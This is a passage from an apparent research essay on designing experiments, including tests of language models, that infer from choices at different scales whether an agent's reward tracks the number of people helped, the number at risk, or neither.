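If the agent will give up 2 units to help ten people and 20 to help a thousand, *b* is ½. The researcher then keeps the number helped at ten and varies the number at risk. Different rewards should produce different patterns of behaviour, if the agent's behaviour follows its reward and the last four designs leave out arousal and recognition.

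| Reward | Vivid price ÷ plain price | Slope for number helped | Slope for number at risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One thought at a time | above 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over everyone at risk | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum over the first ten people noticed | 1 | 1 up to ten, then 0 | 0 |
| Sum over everyone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum with a ceiling of 100 billion | 1 | very close to 1 | 0 |

The last two rewards are almost impossible to tell apart at these numbers. To separate them, the researcher would have to offer tiny chances of helping trillions of people. The researcher could also have an unknown sender repeat the same request, adding zeros to the claimed number of people each time, to test whether how much the agent will give up depends on the evidence or only on the claimed number.

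For language models, each version should also appear in a separate conversation and in many different wordings. The prompt should ask for advice, not for the answer a typical person would give.

Any agent should also be tested on numbers much larger than those in its training. Forethought suggests training an AI on gambles worth less than $1,000 and then testing it on gambles worth up to $100,000. Similarly, an agent that had learned to help groups of up to a dozen could be tested on a choice between helping a hundred people and helping ten thousand.
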